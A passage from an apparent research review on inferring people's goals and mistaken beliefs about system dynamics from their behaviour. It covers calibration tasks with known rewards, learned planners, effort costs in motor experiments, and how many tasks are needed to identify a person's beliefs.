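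None of these systems appears to fit a mistaken dynamics model. *A Bilateral Teleoperation Framework for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) attributes the remaining errors to imperfect hand tracking, inaccurate translation of hand movements to the robot, delays and human variability, and does not list mistaken beliefs. Lunar Lander is still used as a test, for example in *FlashBack* (2025). In that study's separate experiment with a real robot, one participant said that direct control made it easy to overshoot, especially when moving down.

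Researchers could often fit such a model without collecting new kinds of data. Genua and colleagues told participants which items to pick and in what order, and participants in *Assistron* had to reproduce an arrangement of objects shown in a picture. The experimenters knew these goals even though the robot was not given them, so the sessions could also have served as calibration tasks.

The closest successor to the Lunar Lander study seems to be by Tian and colleagues, who let a person's internal model change with experience. They fitted their model of learning to data from 12 people who used hand gestures to steer a robot arm toward known goals. They then tested it on ten others, who controlled an arm that drifted to one side. In one condition, the robot altered participants' commands to teach them about the drift, at first by exaggerating it. Participants' commands were closer to optimal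 when the robot taught them than when they learned alone (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). Tian and colleagues could not observe what participants believed either, so they measured the distance from the optimal command instead. Someone who had only become quicker at correcting the drift might also have improved on that measure.

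## Learning a person's whole way of planning from known rewards

Reddy and colleagues let people's beliefs about the dynamics vary but assumed everyone plans soft-optimally, so slow reactions can appear in their fit as false beliefs about physics. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using tasks with known rewards to learn the entire planner, biases included. In simulation, this worked better on average than assuming people are optimal or soft-optimal, but it did not help with simulated people who were wrong about what their actions would do.

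### What a planner includes

A planner can be written as a function D that takes an environment w and a reward function R and returns a policy:

π = D(w, R)

Shah and colleagues let D be any planner that a particular neural network can compute. Such a planner can include a false belief about the dynamics, since it can plan with the wrong transition probabilities. It can also include habits unrelated to the dynamics. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days, some of them take the $100 immediately. They understand what each choice does but give immediate rewards extra weight, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting.

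A learned planner gives the probability of each action but not the result the person expected from it. An observer can use these probabilities to infer a goal, but internal-to-real transfer also needs the expected result.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah discussed whether it makes sense to give the planner an accurate description of the world when many human errors come from misunderstanding it. Shah answered that the network could learn a distorted version of the transition probabilities. But the distortion would be the same in every environment, so the network would not capture the error of someone who misreads one particular situation.

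### The value iteration network

Value iteration is a standard way to find the best policy. It starts by setting every state's value to zero, then repeatedly recalculates Q and V as in the soft Bellman equations, but with V(s) equal to the largest Q(s, a) instead of a softened maximum. Each round accounts for rewards one move farther away.

On a grid, a move can only lead to a nearby square, and the chance of slipping is the same everywhere. The expected value of the next state is therefore a weighted average of the neighbouring squares' values, with the same weights across the grid. Image-recognition networks use the same operation, called convolution, and another standard operation that picks the largest of several numbers. A value iteration network chains these operations and leaves the weights adjustable.

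In an invented example, the square above a traveller has a value of 10, the one to the left −20 and the one to the right 0. A move up succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Without discounting, moving up is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6, so a traveller who knows the odds prefers a safe detour worth 7. An overconfident traveller who thinks these probabilities are 0.96 and 0.02 values the move at 0.96 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.2 and goes up. If the observer knows the rewards, the network can reproduce this choice by shifting its weights for "up" toward the traveller's false probabilities.

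Shah and colleagues used the network in two steps:

1. Hold the known rewards fixed, and adjust the network's weights until its policies match the person's policies on those grids.
2. Hold the weights fixed, and adjust the guessed rewards of each new grid until the network's policy matches the person's policy there.

Both steps use gradient descent. The second step can use it because one can calculate how a small change in any square's reward would change the network's predicted actions.

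They also tried a version without known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted its weights and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty, and their moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, one was myopic and saw only nearby rewards, and two were hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresaw future temptations. An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that made soft-optimal choices from the same Q-values.

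For each demonstrator, the method received 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. Shah and colleagues then computed the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the attainable true reward it earned. These are the percentages, averaged over ten runs:

| Demonstrator | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned without them | Soft-optimal choice assumed | Optimality assumed |
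|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 67.0 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 87.5 |
| Underconfident | 86.7 | 88.5 | 74.7 | 88.0 |
| Noisy overconfident | 79.2 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 7.0 |
| Noisy underconfident | 91.2 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 86.7 |

All four methods used a value iteration network, so that they differed only in what the network had learned to imitate.

Known rewards raised the average by only 3.1 points over the version without them. Shah told Filan he had expected a much larger benefit. The whole gain came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, whose scores rose from about 76 to about 99. Over the other ten demonstrators, the version without known rewards averaged slightly higher, at 88.4 against 87.7.

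Shah and colleagues suggest that this version benefited from starting with an optimal planner, which was already close to most of the demonstrators. An observer could combine the two ideas by starting from an optimal planner and then adjusting it to the calibration tasks, but Shah and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Demonstrators who misjudged the odds

For the four demonstrators with wrong transition probabilities, the calibrated planner never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. But an observer who didn't know which assumption suited each demonstrator would do better on average with the calibrated planner, which averaged 84.8 across the four, compared with 80.2 for always assuming soft-optimal choice and 67.3 for always assuming optimality. Calibration therefore saved the observer from having to know whether a demonstrator was noisy, but there is little sign that it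 corrected for the false beliefs.

There was also almost no error to correct, because ignoring the demonstrator's false beliefs lowered the score by at most 0.6 points. Shah and colleagues repeated the inference with an exact planner that assumed an optimal demonstrator. It scored 98.1 on the optimal demonstrator, 97.5 on the overconfident one and 98.9 on the underconfident one.

Shah explained in the interview that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An overconfident demonstrator may take a riskier route to that square, but the destination still shows which square it is. The study is therefore a poor test of whether calibration can correct false beliefs about dynamics. A better test would use grids where such beliefs change the destination, as they do for Hong and colleagues' traveller beside the lava.

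### The cost of approximate planning

An optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn, so its results show what the network itself cost. The score fell from 98.1 with the exact planner to 86.9 with the network trained on known rewards. (The paper's text gives 86.2 for the version without known rewards, but in its full results this figure belongs to a variant that alternates between adjusting the weights and the rewards. The main version scored 88.5.)

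One likely reason is that the network performed only ten rounds of value iteration, which is enough to account for rewards up to about ten moves away. Opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart even without walls. Shah thought his network had too few rounds to represent optimal planning exactly.

Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner, but that is true only if the exact planner's assumptions are roughly right. On the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner's score fell to 8.7 because it did not allow for random mistakes. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9, compared with 89.5 for the calibrated network.

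Assuming too much noise did far less damage than assuming too little. The network trained to expect soft-optimal choices still scored 73.9 on the optimal demonstrator. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found the same asymmetry in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They advise observers who are unsure how rational people are to underestimate it.

### Good predictions with the wrong reward

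Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and rewards together without known rewards or an optimal starting point. The inferred rewards were useless, scoring 2.6 for every demonstrator, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Yet this version was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent, although the rewards it inferred were nearly perfect. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all of these figures. Someone choosing between these methods by how well they predicted actions would have picked the one that learned nothing about the goal.

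### How much freedom a person's data can support

Each of the 7,000 calibration policies gives an action for every open square of a grid, which is at least half of its 196 squares. At one grid per minute, a person would need 117 hours to fill them all in. Shah and colleagues did not test smaller numbers of policies, so fewer might have been enough. But a network that can represent many ways of planning needs enough data to rule most of them out. Each Lunar Lander player provided 45 unassisted landings, which is a more realistic amount to ask of a person.

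Ghosal and colleagues instead calibrated a single number, β, which measures how reliably a person picks better actions. Their simulations used four known rewards, with five responses to each. The fitted β improved reward inference for myopic demonstrators, but not for optimistic ones, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimistic demonstrator also varied more from one reward to another, so a value fitted on calibration tasks was less likely to suit the target task. Changing β only makes choices more or less random, so it can't represent a false belief, which pushes choices in a particular direction.

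A model with a few well-chosen parameters lies between these extremes. Banerjee and colleagues estimated three attention biases from 125 simulated drives per driver. Such a model can be useful without being exactly right. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), an observer who knew the type of a demonstrator's bias but was wrong about its strength often inferred rewards much better than one who assumed soft-optimal choice. Shah and colleagues also recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. The observer still has to guess the right type of bias, which was the difficulty with Rafferty and colleagues' lists.

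### Tests on people since 2019

No one appears to have repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with people, but several studies have tested parts of it.

Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give demonstrations and choose between pairs of routes for five known rewards. They fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. This improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for the choices between routes, which people found easy. Unlike the Lunar Lander experiment, this study used people's behaviour on known goals to infer a goal withheld from the algorithm, but it calibrated only one number, β.

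Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate 10 people playing Lunar Lander, then inferred the landing pad's position from the network's play. Their inferences became more accurate as their assumed model of the player became more like the network. This suggests that a better model of real human errors helps with inferring goals, but they did not test this on the people's own play.

Driving-simulator studies also provide some evidence. Ghosal and colleagues cite *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) as a case where calibration worked with people. A later study, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), used estimates of how a person's demonstrations fell short to give that person feedback. The feedback improved the demonstrations, and the robot that learned from them did better on new tasks (p = 0.045). The aim there was to teach the robot a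 skill, not to infer an unknown goal.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses in the game Minecraft over 18 sessions, with the finished house displayed as a transparent blueprint. They then trained a network to predict each action from the current state and the blueprint, so the network is a learned planner.

By itself, the network completed 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95 per cent. Its small errors seem to have accumulated. When Laidlaw and colleagues combined the network with a search for actions that would advance the building, the figure rose to 91 per cent, and the combined model still predicted people's actions far better than a purely optimal builder did. The search supplied knowledge about planning that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples, which may be why 18 sessions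 were enough.

They then used this model of a builder to train an assistant that could not see the blueprint. Sixteen people built houses that were new to the assistant, and they needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. The participants did not try assistants trained with other builder models, so their results can't be used to determine how much the learned planner contributed. In simulation, assistants trained with near-optimal builders did worst. The game also gave little opportunity to test mistaken beliefs about dynamics, since placing a block does what most players expect.

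Other researchers still infer the planner and the reward together. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled people as looking different distances ahead in different situations. They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In episodes left out of the fit, it predicted 65 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 72 per cent in the overtaking task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method. Shah and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such gains as evidence that the inferred reward is right. Both tasks were games that scored players by fixed rules, so the experimenters could have used the scores as known rewards and fitted only how far ahead people looked.

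## Whether people pursue the goal they are given

A calibration task works only if the person pursues the goal the observer assumes. One reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper accepted that rewards are easy to specify in video games, but asked how anyone would make a person optimise a given reward in a real application. Another suspected that people who badly misunderstand a system usually change what they are trying to achieve. The Lunar Lander players may have done this. By their own ratings, they nearly always crashed when they flew without help, and after twenty crashes a player may stop aiming for the flags and just try to touch down gently. An observer who assumed the player still wanted to land between the flags would attribute the odd flying to a false belief about the physics.

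### Paying people to adopt a goal

Experimental economists have a similar problem when they need participants to want something worthless, such as a token. They usually solve it by paying for the token. In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) called the reasoning behind this induced value theory. It starts from nonsatiation, the condition that if two options cost nothing to choose and differ only in how much money they bring, a person who cares only about their own reward will take the one that brings more.

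Suppose tokens cost $3.50 each, and the experimenter pays a participant $5 for the first token they bring, $4 for the second and $3 for the third. The participant makes $2 by buying two tokens and $1.50 by buying one or three. Anyone who prefers more money to less will buy two, so the experimenter can predict the purchase without knowing how much the participant likes money.

Fitting an internal dynamics model also requires knowing how much the person values each outcome, because soft-optimal choice depends on how much better one action is than another. Someone who barely cares about an extra dollar will choose the worse action more often than someone who badly wants it. In a risky task, whether a difficult landing is worth attempting depends on how good a landing is compared with how bad a crash is. Payments fix that comparison only if every dollar is worth the same to the person.

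Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, adds that people care about things other than the payment. They may value an outcome for its own sake, compare their earnings with other people's, or find it tiring to think, calculate and act. Experimenters can respond by keeping each participant's payments private and making the rewards large compared with the difficulty of the task. In two of Smith's experimental markets, participants also received five cents per trade to make up for the trouble of trading.

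These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Smith points out that a payment sets the gross value of an outcome, but its net value remains unknown because nobody observes how burdensome the participant finds the effort. Smith thought good design could avoid this problem in many laboratory experiments, but expected some loss of control whenever effort depends on how much of the rewarded activity a person does. This applies to steering because pushing harder takes more effort, and the pushes are the data the observer wants to explain.

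### Pointing for money

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003) paid people to touch a green circle on a screen quickly and fined them for touching a red circle that partly overlapped it. Because fast movements are imprecise, the best place to aim is off the green circle's centre, away from the red circle. The best distance from the centre depends on the fine and on how widely the person's touches scatter. People aimed close to the best place.

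A later study, *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, compared where adults aimed with where they should have aimed, given their own precision. On average, for each extra millimetre they should have shifted their aim, they shifted it by 0.97 millimetres. Payments or points can therefore control behaviour quite precisely, at least in a task this simple.

However, someone who aims well might be making two mistakes that cancel out, such as caring too little about the fine and overestimating their scatter. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* notes that such studies are not very sensitive tests of what people know about their errors.

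People do not always come so close to the optimum. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, participants had to press a button 2.3 seconds after a signal. They earned up to 100 points for pressing just before that moment and nothing for pressing after it, so the best plan was to aim a little early. They saw their timing and score after every attempt, but their plans were still suboptimal after 2,250 attempts.

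Participants might have overestimated their own precision, or they might have enjoyed taking the risk. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* found that showing people how much their movements varied did not improve their choices in a similar reaching task. This makes overestimated precision a less likely explanation, although people may also fail to use information they have. If participants were seeking risk, they were maximising something other than the points the experimenters had told them to maximise.

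### The penalty people really apply to errors

Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *The Loss Function of Sensorimotor Learning*, measured how bad people consider errors of different sizes. They controlled how lopsided a person's errors were and measured how the person's average aim changed. The penalty people placed on an error grew roughly with its square when the error was small, but more slowly when it was large.

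How a person weighs large misses against small ones can affect what an observer infers about their beliefs. Suppose that a cursor appears at a person's hand on three trials out of four, and 20 millimetres to the right on the fourth. The target extends four millimetres to each side of its centre. A person who wants as many hits as possible should ignore the shift, and will hit the target 75 per cent of the time. Someone who instead wants the smallest average squared error should aim five millimetres to the left of the target's centre, and will never hit it. If an observer assumed that the person aiming to the left wanted hits, they would have to conclude that the person expected the cursor to appear five millimetres to the right of their hand.

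Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*. They told 30 people to "hit the target" and had each make 2,000 reaches with a cursor that shifted by varying amounts. Ten of them also earned two cents, heard a pleasant sound and saw the target grow whenever they hit it, but only on trials with the clearest view of the cursor. These rewards made no detectable difference (p = 0.956), and on average all the groups aimed about a millimetre from the point that minimised squared error.

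Cashaback and colleagues made that comparison on trials where participants saw no cursor and could earn nothing, which weakens it. But a second experiment, in which all feedback came at the target, gave the same result. Participants who saw their errors and were rewarded for hits still minimised approximately squared error, and repeatedly missed. Those who learned only whether they had hit the target maximised their hits. The reward was only two cents, but the same kind of reward was enough to change where people aimed when they couldn't see their errors.

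### Effort that looks like a belief

People also save effort when an experimenter wants them to be accurate. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2017), in *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, showed 16 people a bar with a disk at each end and asked them to put a finger where the bar would balance. A cursor showed the finger's position but disappeared during the reach. On two thirds of the test trials, it reappeared to one side of the finger, and participants had three seconds to correct the error.

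When the disks were the same size, participants knew that the bar would balance in the middle, and they fully corrected the error. When the sizes differed, they were less sure of the balance point and corrected only part of the error, just enough to keep their scores from falling noticeably. Acerbi and colleagues explained this by adding a cost of effort to the participants' goal. An observer who left out that cost might have thought that shifting the cursor had changed where participants believed the bar would balance.

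With a control that people don't fully understand, effort can look like a belief that the control is more powerful than it is. In an invented example, a person pushes a lever to move a cursor 10 centimetres to a target. A push of size u really moves the cursor u centimetres, but the person expects it to move g × u centimetres. They choose the push that minimises

w (10 − g u)² + c u²

where w is how much they care about accuracy and c is how much they dislike effort. The best push is

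u = 10 w g / (w g² + c)

Suppose the person understands the lever perfectly, so g is 1, and suppose w is 1 and c is 0.25. They push 8 and knowingly stop two centimetres short, because the last part isn't worth the effort. An observer who ignores effort assumes the person expected to reach the target, and concludes that the person believes the lever is 10/8, or 1.25, times as powerful as it is.

Adding targets at other distances does not reveal the mistake. The person always pushes 80 per cent of the distance, so the false model predicts every new trial perfectly.

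It even gives the right goal as long as the stakes stay the same, since a push of 8 does mean the person wants to go 10 centimetres. But if accuracy matters four times as much in the target task, the person pushes 9.4 to go 10 centimetres, and the observer infers that they want to go 11.8.

### Estimating private costs together with beliefs

An observer can try to estimate how much a person wants to avoid effort, instead of assuming that they don't mind it. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a method that estimates a person's or animal's beliefs and private costs at the same time. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* describes the idea behind it, which is that animals may act rationally while solving a different problem from the one on which experimenters evaluate them.

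Wu and colleagues simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the animal can't see it, but the colour of each box gives an unreliable clue. At each step the animal can wait, walk or press a button to open the box beside it. Problems with hidden states like this are called partially observable Markov decision processes. The animal acts on its belief, the probability it gives to each box containing food, which it updates as it sees colours and opens boxes.

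The simulated animal was wrong about how the boxes worked. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step when there was none and disappeared with probability 0.05 when there was some, but the animal thought these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. If it ignored the colours, it would put the chance of food three steps after emptying the box at 44 per cent, when the real chance was 37 per cent. Wu and colleagues fixed the value of food at 1. The animal's private penalties were 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.2 for each step of walking, and it gained 0.2 from resting between the boxes.

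The method approximately recovered the simulated animal's beliefs and the costs of its actions from 5,000 time steps of colours, locations, rewards and actions. The fitted animal apparently expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, and a higher cost of pressing the button made up for this. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the fitted values, it behaved much like the original, so a close match in behaviour did not show that the method had correctly separated beliefs from costs.

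For example, suppose food is worth 1, and an animal thinks a box has a 0.5 chance of containing food and loses 0.3 by pressing. It expects to gain 0.2. An animal that thinks the chance is 0.6 and loses 0.4 by pressing expects to gain the same. If the food were worth twice as much, the first animal would expect to gain 0.7 and the second 0.8. Over many steps, the animals may also differ in when they return to a box, which gives the method more evidence for telling them apart.

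Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, took a similar approach to movement. Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring costs and other internal quantities from the way someone controls a system. Their observer sees only the movement, while the person's commands and what the person perceives are both hidden. In a simulated reaching task, they assumed that a person minimises

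(final distance from target)² + c_v × (final speed)² + c_a × (sum of squared commands)

Only the target is known, and the costs c_v and c_a are private. The method estimated both costs and how noisy the person's movements and perceptions were. Straub and colleagues tested it on four tasks, with 100 simulated people per task and 50 movements from each person. They compared it with an existing method that does not model the person's uncertainty about where they are.

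| Task | Median error of the new method | Median error of the existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

They also simulated someone who has to reach a target in a dark room and can judge their own position better near a lamp. The person goes to the lamp first and then to the target. Both methods identified the target, but the existing method also inferred that the person liked being in the part of the room near the lamp. The new method correctly inferred that the person went there to find out where they were.

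So methods of this kind can separate a private cost from uncertainty when the two affect movement differently. None of these tests included a person who misjudged how powerful their control was. With the lever, an observer could not separate that mistake from effort at a single level of payment, because the observer learns only the ratio of push to distance, which depends on both g and c. Straub and colleagues warn that fitting more unknowns can leave several solutions that explain the data. The people in their tests were also all simulated, and planned in roughly the way the method assumes.

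### Goals that nobody states

Mistaken beliefs can also hide part of a person's goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks a robot for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to pass certain landmarks on the way. They may want to see those landmarks but not say so, because they think every route passes them. The robot then sends them by metro, and they miss the landmarks.

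Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every way to the goal passes through it. They assume that any sub-goals the user leaves unstated are bottlenecks in the user's model, even if the robot knows ways around them. The robot starts with a set of models that the user might have, finds the bottlenecks in each, and works out which combinations it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit all the bottlenecks, it doesn't need to ask the user anything. Otherwise it asks about individual states, in an order that minimises the expected cost of asking.

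For example, suppose the tourist wants to cross the river, pass the city centre and see the market, each with probability one half. The robot can combine the river with the city centre, but can't combine the market with either. If it asks about the market first and the answer is no, it can visit the other two without asking about them. Starting with the market takes 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2.25 when starting with the river.

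An observer who had fitted the tourist's internal dynamics model could give the robot a shorter list of possible models, so the robot would probably need to ask fewer questions. But unstated sub-goals can also make the fitted model less accurate. If an experimenter tells someone to go to the museum and they walk across the river, they may not know about the metro, or they may want the view. An observer who treats the museum as the whole goal will infer ignorance in both cases. Asking participants afterwards whether they cared about anything besides the stated goal would catch some of these errors, since people can often recognise something they wanted but didn't think to mention.

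### Checks on the goal

Paying by outcome gives people a reason to adopt the goal, but the experimenter has to choose the outcome carefully. Golub and colleagues, for example, gave their monkeys water whether or not they aimed straight. When people can see how far they miss, Cashaback and colleagues' results suggest paying them for keeping their errors small rather than for hits. Participants in that study minimised squared error anyway, so this payment would reward what people already tend to do. Paying for hits worked when participants could not see their errors, but hiding errors also makes it harder for people to control an unfamiliar system.

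Varying the payment helps separate effort from belief. If the experimenter multiplies the payment for accuracy, and the person's concern for accuracy grows in proportion, the person with the lever behaves like this:

| Payment for accuracy | Push | Apparent belief about the lever's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 1.02 |

Someone who really believed that the lever was 1.25 times as powerful, and didn't mind the effort, would push 8 every time. For a person with both a false belief and a dislike of effort, the apparent belief is

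g + c / (w g)

which approaches the true belief g as the payment grows. People who already care about accuracy for its own sake will respond less to a given increase in payment. The apparent belief should still fall if effort is part of the explanation, but the observer can't calculate g as easily.

The experimenter can also include a task whose dynamics the person surely knows, such as pushing the same lever on a setting they have used for weeks. Mistaken beliefs can't explain what the person does there, so the observer can use that task to estimate effort, the penalty for errors and slow reactions. A push of 8 on the familiar setting shows that c is 0.25 when w is 1.

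Suppose the person then pushes 6 on an unfamiliar setting. If they didn't mind effort, this would mean they believed the lever was 1.67 times as powerful as on the familiar setting. If they do mind effort, with c at 0.25, two beliefs fit the push equally well. They may think the lever is 1.5 times as powerful, so a smaller push is enough, or they may think it is only a sixth as powerful, so a full effort isn't worthwhile. Raising the payment so that accuracy matters four times as much would distinguish these beliefs, because someone who thinks the lever is strong would push 6.5 and someone who thinks it is weak would push 18.5.

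## How many calibration tasks are needed

A single task may reveal little about a person's beliefs, even if the person pursues the goal the experimenter sets, because many different beliefs lead to the same choices. The studies described so far used very different amounts of data. Reddy and colleagues' players each flew 45 unassisted episodes to nine landing sites, while Shah and colleagues trained their network on 7,000 policies. The number of tasks an observer needs depends mainly on how many ways the person could be mistaken.

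### One task

With a single task, the fitted model could have every button lead straight to the goal, as described earlier. All the buttons would then be equally good, so strictly this model fits only someone who presses them at random. A weak penalty ρ can hide the mismatch, but even a strict fit has too much freedom, because it can make whichever button the person prefers more likely to reach the goal.

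Suppose reaching a goal on the right is worth 5, and a person who plans one step ahead presses left 90 per cent of the time. Under soft-optimal choice, pressing left must be worth 2.2 more to them than pressing right, so they must think their probability of reaching the goal is 0.44 higher if they press left. They may think that left succeeds with probability 0.44 and right never does, or that left succeeds with probability 0.94 and right with probability 0.50. They may also believe that left leads to any goal the experimenter names.

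A second task, with the goal on the left, helps with the last possibility. If the person now presses right, they probably think the buttons are reversed. If they press left as often as before, they would have to think that left reaches both ends more often than right does, which is possible only if they think the right button often does nothing.

### Counting the unknowns

A simple count, which does not come from any of these studies, gives a minimum number of tasks. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the observer knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in each state. The probabilities in a state add up to one, so each task supplies S(A − 1) separate numbers. If the person could believe anything about where actions lead, their internal dynamics model has SA(S − 1) unknowns. To have at least as many numbers as unknowns, the observer needs

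number of tasks ≥ SA(S − 1) / S(A − 1) = A(S − 1) / (A − 1)

Reddy and colleagues' grid has 49 squares and four moves, so this comes to 64 tasks. But if each task is to reach one of the squares, there are only 49 possible tasks.

The number falls quickly when the observer can rule out most mistakes in advance:

| What the person may be wrong about | Unknowns | Minimum number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
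| Where every move leads, in every square | 9,408 | 64 |
| The same, except for one move they understand | 7,056 | 48 |
| Which button makes which move, separately in each square | 588 | 4 |
| Which button makes which move, the same everywhere | 12 | 1 |
| One physical quantity, such as game speed | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the action-intent prior described earlier. In general it requires A tasks, however large the grid is.

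These are minimums for continuous unknowns. When the observer has a short list of candidate beliefs, as Rafferty and colleagues did, one task may be enough to identify the right candidate, but it may not be if two candidates predict the same choices.

### Beliefs that never affect a choice

Having enough numbers does not guarantee an answer, because some of them may repeat what the observer already knows. As Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, soft-optimal choices reveal only differences between the values of actions:

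log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

For a person who looks only one step ahead, and whose reward depends only on where they land, this becomes

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)] × R(s′), with the sum over all next states s′

The observer can therefore learn how a person's beliefs about the results of two actions differ, but not the beliefs themselves. A person who thinks that left reaches a square with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 chooses exactly like someone who thinks the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The observer cannot distinguish these two people by adding more tasks of this kind.

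In the 49-square grid, 48 tasks would reveal everything that such a person's choices can reveal. The observer could calculate the choices on a 49th task from the others, because rewarding all the squares equally gives the person no reason to prefer any move. Those 48 tasks determine 7,056 of the 9,408 numbers and leave the other 2,352 unknown.

People who are certain are an exception. If the probability a person gives to reaching the square is higher by 1 for left than for right, they must think that left always reaches it and right never does, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

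A person's choices also reveal more about each move if they look further ahead, because the value of landing in a square then depends on what they expect to happen from there. But one ambiguity remains. Suppose someone adds five percentage points to the chance of landing in square X and takes five from square Y, wherever they are and whichever button they press. This changes every action's value by the same amount, so it never affects a choice. In the grid, 48 unknowns of this kind would remain after any number of tasks, unless limits such as the one on certainty excluded them.

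### Paying for the result of one action

An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the reward depend on the action as well as on where it leads. For example, they could pay $1 if the person presses left and lands in a particular square, or 50 cents for pressing right, wherever they land. Someone who cares only about expected earnings will usually press left if they think it reaches the square more than half the time. Varying the sure payment reveals how likely they think left is to reach the square. If these payments vary enough from task to task, 64 tasks are sufficient for the person who looks one step ahead.

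*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a similar idea to recover transition probabilities from the choices of an artificial agent. The agent can satisfy its goal in either of two ways:

1. Take action a first, then produce a chosen transition at most k times in n attempts.
2. Take action b first, then produce the same transition more than k times in n attempts.

The agent's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. By changing k, the observer can find where the agent switches. The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at reaching such goals, its choices determine an approximate model of the real environment.

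The same questions should reveal what probability a mistaken person believes in. Suppose the person thinks that a button works 70 per cent of the time, and n is 10. They will bet on more than six successes but not on more than seven, so the observer can infer that they believe the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Finding the point where they stop betting takes at most four questions if they always choose the likelier option. The observer needs to see only the first action each time, so the person doesn't have to make the ten attempts and learn from them.

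Questioning someone about thousands of transitions this way would be impractical, but an observer may care about only a few. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that agents perform better on some tasks than others, and builds small sets of goals that each isolate one transition.

### Working lives as a series of tasks

Economists have found conditions under which choices do identify beliefs. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, consider someone who makes the same kind of decision, such as whether to work, every year until a known final year. The person's beliefs and payoffs stay the same, but their choices change as fewer years remain to plan for. Each year therefore acts like a new task with the same internal dynamics.

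The final year is especially useful because choices made then depend only on the payoffs, not on beliefs about the future. The observer can use these choices to infer how much better or worse each action is than the others, and can treat these payoffs as known when interpreting the earlier years, much as in a calibration task.

If J is the number of states, An and colleagues need data from this many years:

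| What the observer knows in advance | Final year observed | Final year not observed |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs about one action in one state | 2J − 2 | 2J |
| The person's beliefs about one action in every state | J − 1 | J + 1 |

The middle column matches the count above. With two actions, A(S − 1)/(A − 1) equals 2S − 2, and knowing the beliefs about one action reduces it to S − 1. This suggests the count is a reasonable guide when the tasks differ enough and the observer already knows something about the person's beliefs.

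An and colleagues need that prior knowledge because of the ambiguity described above, in which all the person's beliefs shift together. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has a similar requirement. Kang shows that when the observer knows the dynamics, knowing the reward for one action in each state is enough to work out the rewards for all the others. This is a good reason for calibration tasks to include an action that the person surely understands, such as a stop button they have used for years.

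*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a related result about firms that may misjudge their competitors. The result requires estimates of a firm's beliefs at two values of a variable that meets certain conditions. Researchers who applied it found evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King.

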